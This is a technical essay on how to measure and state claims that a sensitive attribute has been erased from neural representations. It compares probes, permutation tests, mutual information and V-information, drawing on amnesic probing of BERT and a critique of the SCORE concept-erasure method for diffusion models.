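Simai and colleagues conclude that their main findings do not depend on the kind of probe, but the differences between probes are still informative. On the mention tweets, the nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar training records, beat the four-layer network by more than four points. An accuracy of 57.3% on a balanced attribute implies a leak of at least 0.015 bits, apart from sampling error, which is small but above the 0.01-bit threshold. On Bias in Bios, the same method beat the baseline by 3.1 points, which would be about six standard errors on a test set of 10,000 biographies.

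Simai and colleagues ran the permutation test on the two tweet datasets, using a Gaussian kernel, 500 shuffles and a 5% threshold. They tested 20 separate samples of each size.

| Dataset | Representation | 1,000 records | 2,000 records | 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention task | BERT before erasure | 20 of 20 rejected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention task | After erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
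| Sentiment task | BERT before erasure | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment task | After erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the erased representations were independent of race, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance, whatever the sample size. Four or more rejections would happen less than 2% of the time, and ten or more almost never. The erased representations therefore still depend on race in both datasets, so their mutual information with race is above zero. Tests on only 1,000 records showed no sign of this dependence.

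The sentiment tweets also show that probes can miss a dependence. No probe on these tweets beat the baseline by more than one point, although half the tests with 5,000 records rejected independence. One possible reason is that race is unbalanced in the tweets, so a leak may not raise a probe's accuracy.

Erasure weakened the dependence considerably, reducing HSIC on held-out records by a factor of at least 84 on the mention task and 67 on the sentiment task. These factors cannot be converted into bits of mutual information, because two pairs of variables can have the same HSIC and different mutual information, as Simai and colleagues prove in the same paper.

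Simai and colleagues did not report a permutation test for Bias in Bios, so the evidence that gender is nearly gone there comes entirely from probes. The probe results suggest that an observer with similar data and similar models would gain a few percentage points at most. They do not limit how much an observer could gain with much more data or a kind of model that the researchers did not try.

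## Which definition a claim of removal needs

The claim that gender was removed can be about everyone who receives the vectors, about one particular model, or about how a model works internally. Each version needs different evidence, and neither definition of removal is enough to support the last.

### Claims about everyone who receives the vectors

A hospital that publishes X-ray representations cannot control who attacks them, now or later. If it promises that nobody can infer from the file whether a patient has a chest tube (A), the representation Z must be independent of A given whatever else the recipients know (S), so I(Z;A|S) = 0. If it promises only that no feasible attack can infer this, the V-information must be negligible for a class V that covers every feasible attack, which is the standard that encryption meets. Linear guardedness is too weak for either promise.

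The hospital can keep this promise when it controls the distribution of what it releases, for example by adding enough noise of a known kind. If it instead uses an ordinary eraser to edit vectors of 768 numbers, it can report only which attacks failed.

### Claims about one downstream model

A lender who keeps the representations private can make the narrower promise that its scoring model will not use gender. V then only has to include that model and any later use of its scores.

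If the model's weights are fixed, the lender has little need for an information measure, because it can run the model on both groups and compare the decisions. If the lender retrains the model every month, V must contain every model that retraining could produce. If a threshold turns the scores into decisions, V must also include the models with the threshold applied, because a logistic model followed by a threshold is no longer a logistic model.

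For this promise, protection against a bounded class of observers is the better choice even when independence is achievable. Independence would reduce the lender's task accuracy more, and it would add protection only against observers who never see the vectors.

### Claims that a model does not use the attribute

A model uses an attribute if taking the attribute away would change its output. This is a causal claim, but both definitions of removal describe only a statistical association between Z and A. For example, Z might store gender in a coordinate that the next layer multiplies by zero, so Z contains the full bit but the model doesn't use it. Conversely, a scoring model might use each applicant's gender to raise the women's scores until both groups have the same distribution. The scores would then have zero mutual information with gender because the model had used it.

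Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by deleting the property from the model's representations and measuring how much performance drops. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this test to BERT's word prediction. They deleted each property with INLP, which trains a linear classifier to predict it, deletes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than guessing the most common value. They then passed the edited vectors to the layer that predicts the word.

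A linear probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. Deleting that information did not hurt the model's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting coarse part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deleting the property hurt word prediction, so a successful probe is poor evidence that a model uses what the probe found.

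Any large edit can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties with additional erasers. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each edit, with the result for random directions in brackets. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

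| Property deleted | INLP, original run | INLP, repeat | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 7.1% (12.3%) | 8.7% (4.7%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 12.3% (56.5%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 61.9% (89.7%) | 73.0% (90.2%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In the repeat, INLP took 779 projections to delete the dependency labels and 765 to delete the fine tags. BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so deleting the same number of random directions left almost nothing and did more damage than INLP. Those two comparisons therefore give no evidence that BERT uses the labels or tags. LEACE needed only 41 and 45 directions, and random deletions of that size did almost no harm. With LEACE, the apparent importance of dependency labels was 7 percentage points instead of 87, so most of the original drop seems to have come from INLP destroying other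 information.

Random directions are a weak comparison for LEACE because a few dozen of them carry little of the variation in the vectors, whereas directions that separate grammatical classes probably carry a lot, including information about other things. A second check is to give the model the deleted label back and retrain the last layer. After LEACE had deleted the dependency labels, this raised accuracy to 96.6%, compared with 87.1% after INLP. This shows that the label is enough to recover the lost accuracy, but not that the eraser deleted only the label. Elazar and colleagues make the same point, and found that adding labels to unedited vectors also raises accuracy by three to four points.

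One limit of amnesic probing is that INLP and LEACE delete only linear information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part-of-speech tags at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered the tags with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. A model that performs as well after the deletion may therefore still be using the property in a nonlinear form, or may have used it at an earlier layer.

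The other limit is that a classifier also picks up features that merely correlate with the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a trained probe that gave weight to such features even in a setup designed to favour learning only the concept's own. A drop in accuracy after removal may therefore come from losing correlated features. Elazar and colleagues urge caution about interpreting their results causally. Their experiment supports a claim such as "deleting what linear classifiers can find about phrase starts from BERT's last layer does not lower its word accuracy", which is much narrower than "BERT does not use phrase starts".

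### The dispute over what a probe should measure

Researchers who study language models have disagreed over the same two definitions. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues for mutual information. A probe gives only a lower bound on I(Z;A), and a better probe gives a tighter one, so the paper recommends using the best probe researchers can train, however complex it is. Others had worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes. The paper replies that the two are the same in information terms, because no probe can predict A from a Z that carries no information about it.

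The argument of Pimentel and colleagues implies that a perfect probe would tell us about English, not BERT. BERT almost certainly gives every sentence a different set of vectors, so the sentence can in principle be worked out from them. By the data processing inequality, the vectors therefore carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this result, doubt that probing makes sense as they have defined it, and ask for a formal account of how easily information can be extracted.

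Hewitt and colleagues conclude the opposite from the same result. If every sentence were assigned a unique whole number, that number would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, yet the vectors are far more useful. They conclude that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information, and they use the V-information of Xu and colleagues to measure how much information about a property a stated family of probes can extract.

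One objection is that the result now depends on V, which has to be chosen from outside the theory. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and treat V as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property. In practice, estimates of mutual information depend on the probe too. For Basque parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained after seeing BERT's vector, but 0.29 after seeing a simpler vector that ignores context. The true uncertainty cannot be higher with BERT's vector, because that vector determines the word. The probes had learned less from BERT's vectors with the data available.

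Two years later, three of the same researchers proposed a way to choose V. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue that a probe should have exactly the form of the component that will read the representation. They tested this on attention heads, the parts of a language model that compare words with one another, by training new heads to reconstruct each sentence's grammatical tree. English sentences held an estimated 31.2 bits about their trees, and a probe shaped like an attention head extracted up to 28.0 of them from BERT. A more restricted probe, similar to earlier designs, extracted only 23. None of the heads that BERT itself had learned computed weights that closely resembled the trees.

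V-information therefore limits what a component could use but doesn't show what it does use. That limit is enough for the lender's promise, because if no model of the scoring model's form can extract gender, the scoring model cannot either. The gap between 23 and 28 bits also shows the danger of auditing with a probe weaker than the downstream model.

The 2020 argument suits the hospital's promise better, because a restricted probe would understate the leak. For example, the unique whole number that Hewitt and colleagues regard as useless would reveal everything to anyone with the table.

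### When the observer is known in advance

V-information can also be the correct measure when nobody is trying to hide a sensitive attribute. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) describes a game between Alice and Bob. Alice announces a family V of classifiers and a label W that she wants to predict. Bob then designs a representation Z, and Alice picks any of the classifiers in V that best fit her training data. Bob wants every such classifier to do well on new data.

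Bob should maximise I_V(Z→W) instead of mutual information, because mutual information can include information that Alice cannot use. If W is "same" or "different" on the four points, Z has the maximum mutual information with W, but Alice cannot use any of it if she is limited to logistic regression.

He must also stop Alice from memorising her training examples. Suppose she is classifying cats and dogs. If no classifier in V can use Z to predict any division of the cats into two groups, then V cannot distinguish one cat from another, so a classifier that is right about the training cats must also be right about new ones. Dubois and colleagues prove that, when the input determines the label, a representation with both properties ensures that every classifier in V that best fits the training data has the lowest achievable test loss.

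The second property is a form of erasure, in which Bob hides every difference between examples with the same label from the observers in V. When Dubois and colleagues overlaid handwritten digits on photographs and trained more strongly for this property, classifiers in V became worse at identifying the digits.

Hiding these differences from a larger family would also work in theory, provided that V could still predict W, but in practice it did worse. The researchers looked for the classifier that fitted the training data but did worst on new data. Its test loss was 1.41 when Bob had matched Alice's family, 1.54 when he had used a smaller family, and 1.94 when he had used a larger one. The researchers attribute the last result to the difficulty of estimating the quantity for a larger family.

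However, one of their results slightly favors a larger family over the matching one. Across 562 image classifiers, they measured how well the remaining layers could tell apart examples with the same label, and compared this with the gap between training and test accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.471 with the matching family and 0.482 with the larger one.

Dubois and colleagues regard V-information as the correct criterion in this game, not as an estimate of mutual information, because Alice commits to V before Bob starts. If she could switch to a larger family afterwards, Bob's guarantee would no longer cover her.

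### A published claim of independence

Some researchers claim that a trained model can meet the stricter standard. SCORE is a method for making text-to-image models forget a concept, such as a celebrity's face or a kind of object. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) state in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that SCORE theoretically guarantees that the model's outputs become statistically independent of the erased concept. Here A records whether the prompt contains the concept, say a dog, and Z is the generated image.

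SCORE trains the image model against a discriminator, a classifier that predicts A from Z. The argument is that when the discriminator can do no better than chance, the images for both kinds of prompt must have the same distribution, so I(Z;A) = 0.

This argument holds only if the discriminator is unrestricted. The theorem that links chance accuracy to zero mutual information applies to the Bayes-optimal discriminator, the best of all possible predictors. The convergence theorem assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Under these assumptions, and if the kinds of prompt are equally common, chance accuracy implies independence.

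The experiments did not use such a discriminator. Fu and colleagues used one image-recognition network, a CLIP-ResNet encoder, and trained each model for 8,000 steps. Even if that network performs at chance by the end of training, another classifier may still recover the attribute, as a newly trained one did after Elazar and Goldberg's adversary had failed.

Fu and colleagues use a bound from learning theory to claim that the best possible discriminator's error is close to the trained discriminator's measured error, if there are enough images for the flexibility of the discriminator's family. Bounds of this kind compare a classifier's error on a sample with its error on new data, and do not cover better classifiers outside the family. For example, a family whose only member answers "dog" for every image has no flexibility and is wrong half the time, so the claimed bound would certify independence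 even if nobody had erased anything from the model.

Their formula for the remaining leak is also wrong. If e is the error of the best possible discriminator, they claim that

I(Z;A) ≤ log(1/(1 − 2e)).

When the discriminator's error rate e is 0, meaning it is always right, this bound gives a leak of zero. As e approaches one half, the bound allows an unlimited leak. For a balanced attribute, a correct bound is I(Z;A) ≤ 1 − 2e bits, so an error of 49% limits the leak to 0.02 bits. But this requires e to be the error of the best possible discriminator, which no experiment measures.

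Even exact independence would not give users of SCORE what they want. A model that drew a dog for every prompt would satisfy I(Z;A) = 0. Independence also holds only for a given mix of prompts, so a model could ignore the word "dog" and still draw one when asked for a pet that barks. Fu and colleagues argue that independence would carry over to any adversarial prompt, but the data processing inequality covers computation on the images, not new prompts.

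They also claim that if the images are independent of each erased concept separately, they are independent of all of them jointly. The one-time pad is a counterexample. If each of two concepts appears independently in half of the prompts, and a model draws a dark background only when a prompt contains exactly one of them, the background is independent of each concept but reveals whether the prompt contains exactly one.

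The experimental results are good, but they don't test independence. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, a separate detector's accuracy at recognising the erased concept was 0.4% after SCORE, against 1.2% to 15.2% after five other methods. Jailbreak prompts, written to bring the concept back, succeeded 2.3% of the time. These results support only the claim that this detector rarely found the concept and these prompts rarely restored it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that new paraphrases may still elicit traces.

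### What an exact claim states

A reader can check a claim of removal only if it specifies:

- **Attribute:** what the researchers removed and how they labelled it.
- **Place:** which model and layer produced the vectors, which eraser edited them, and what processes them afterwards.
- **Observers:** the class V, or all observers if the claim is independence.
- **Loss and threshold:** for example, at most 0.01 bits or at most 51% accuracy.
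- **Side information:** what the observer knows besides Z.
- **Attacker's training data:** how many labelled records the observer can learn from, and where they come from.
- **Records covered:** the ones used to fit the eraser, or new ones.

"Gender was removed from BERT representations" specifies only the attribute and part of the place. For the eraser of Simai and colleagues, the published figures support this version:

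We edited BERT's vectors for the Bias in Bios biographies to remove binary gender, as inferred from pronouns, and report the best of five training runs. We then trained neural networks, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the edited vectors, with gender labels from the same dataset. On test biographies, none predicted gender with more than 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always choosing the more common gender. The classifiers were given only the vectors, not the professions.

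This is not a claim of zero mutual information, because an accuracy of 56.8% implies a leak of at least 0.009 bits, ignoring sampling error. The claim should also state the number of labelled biographies, since an attacker with more of them might do better.

A claim of exactly zero leakage has to be limited to a smaller class of observers and to the records used to fit the eraser: "After LEACE, no linear model predicts gender better than a constant, under any convex loss, on the biographies used to fit the eraser." Neither version covers an observer who knows each person's profession. Covering that observer requires a separate test within professions, where most erasers tested on this dataset still leaked gender.
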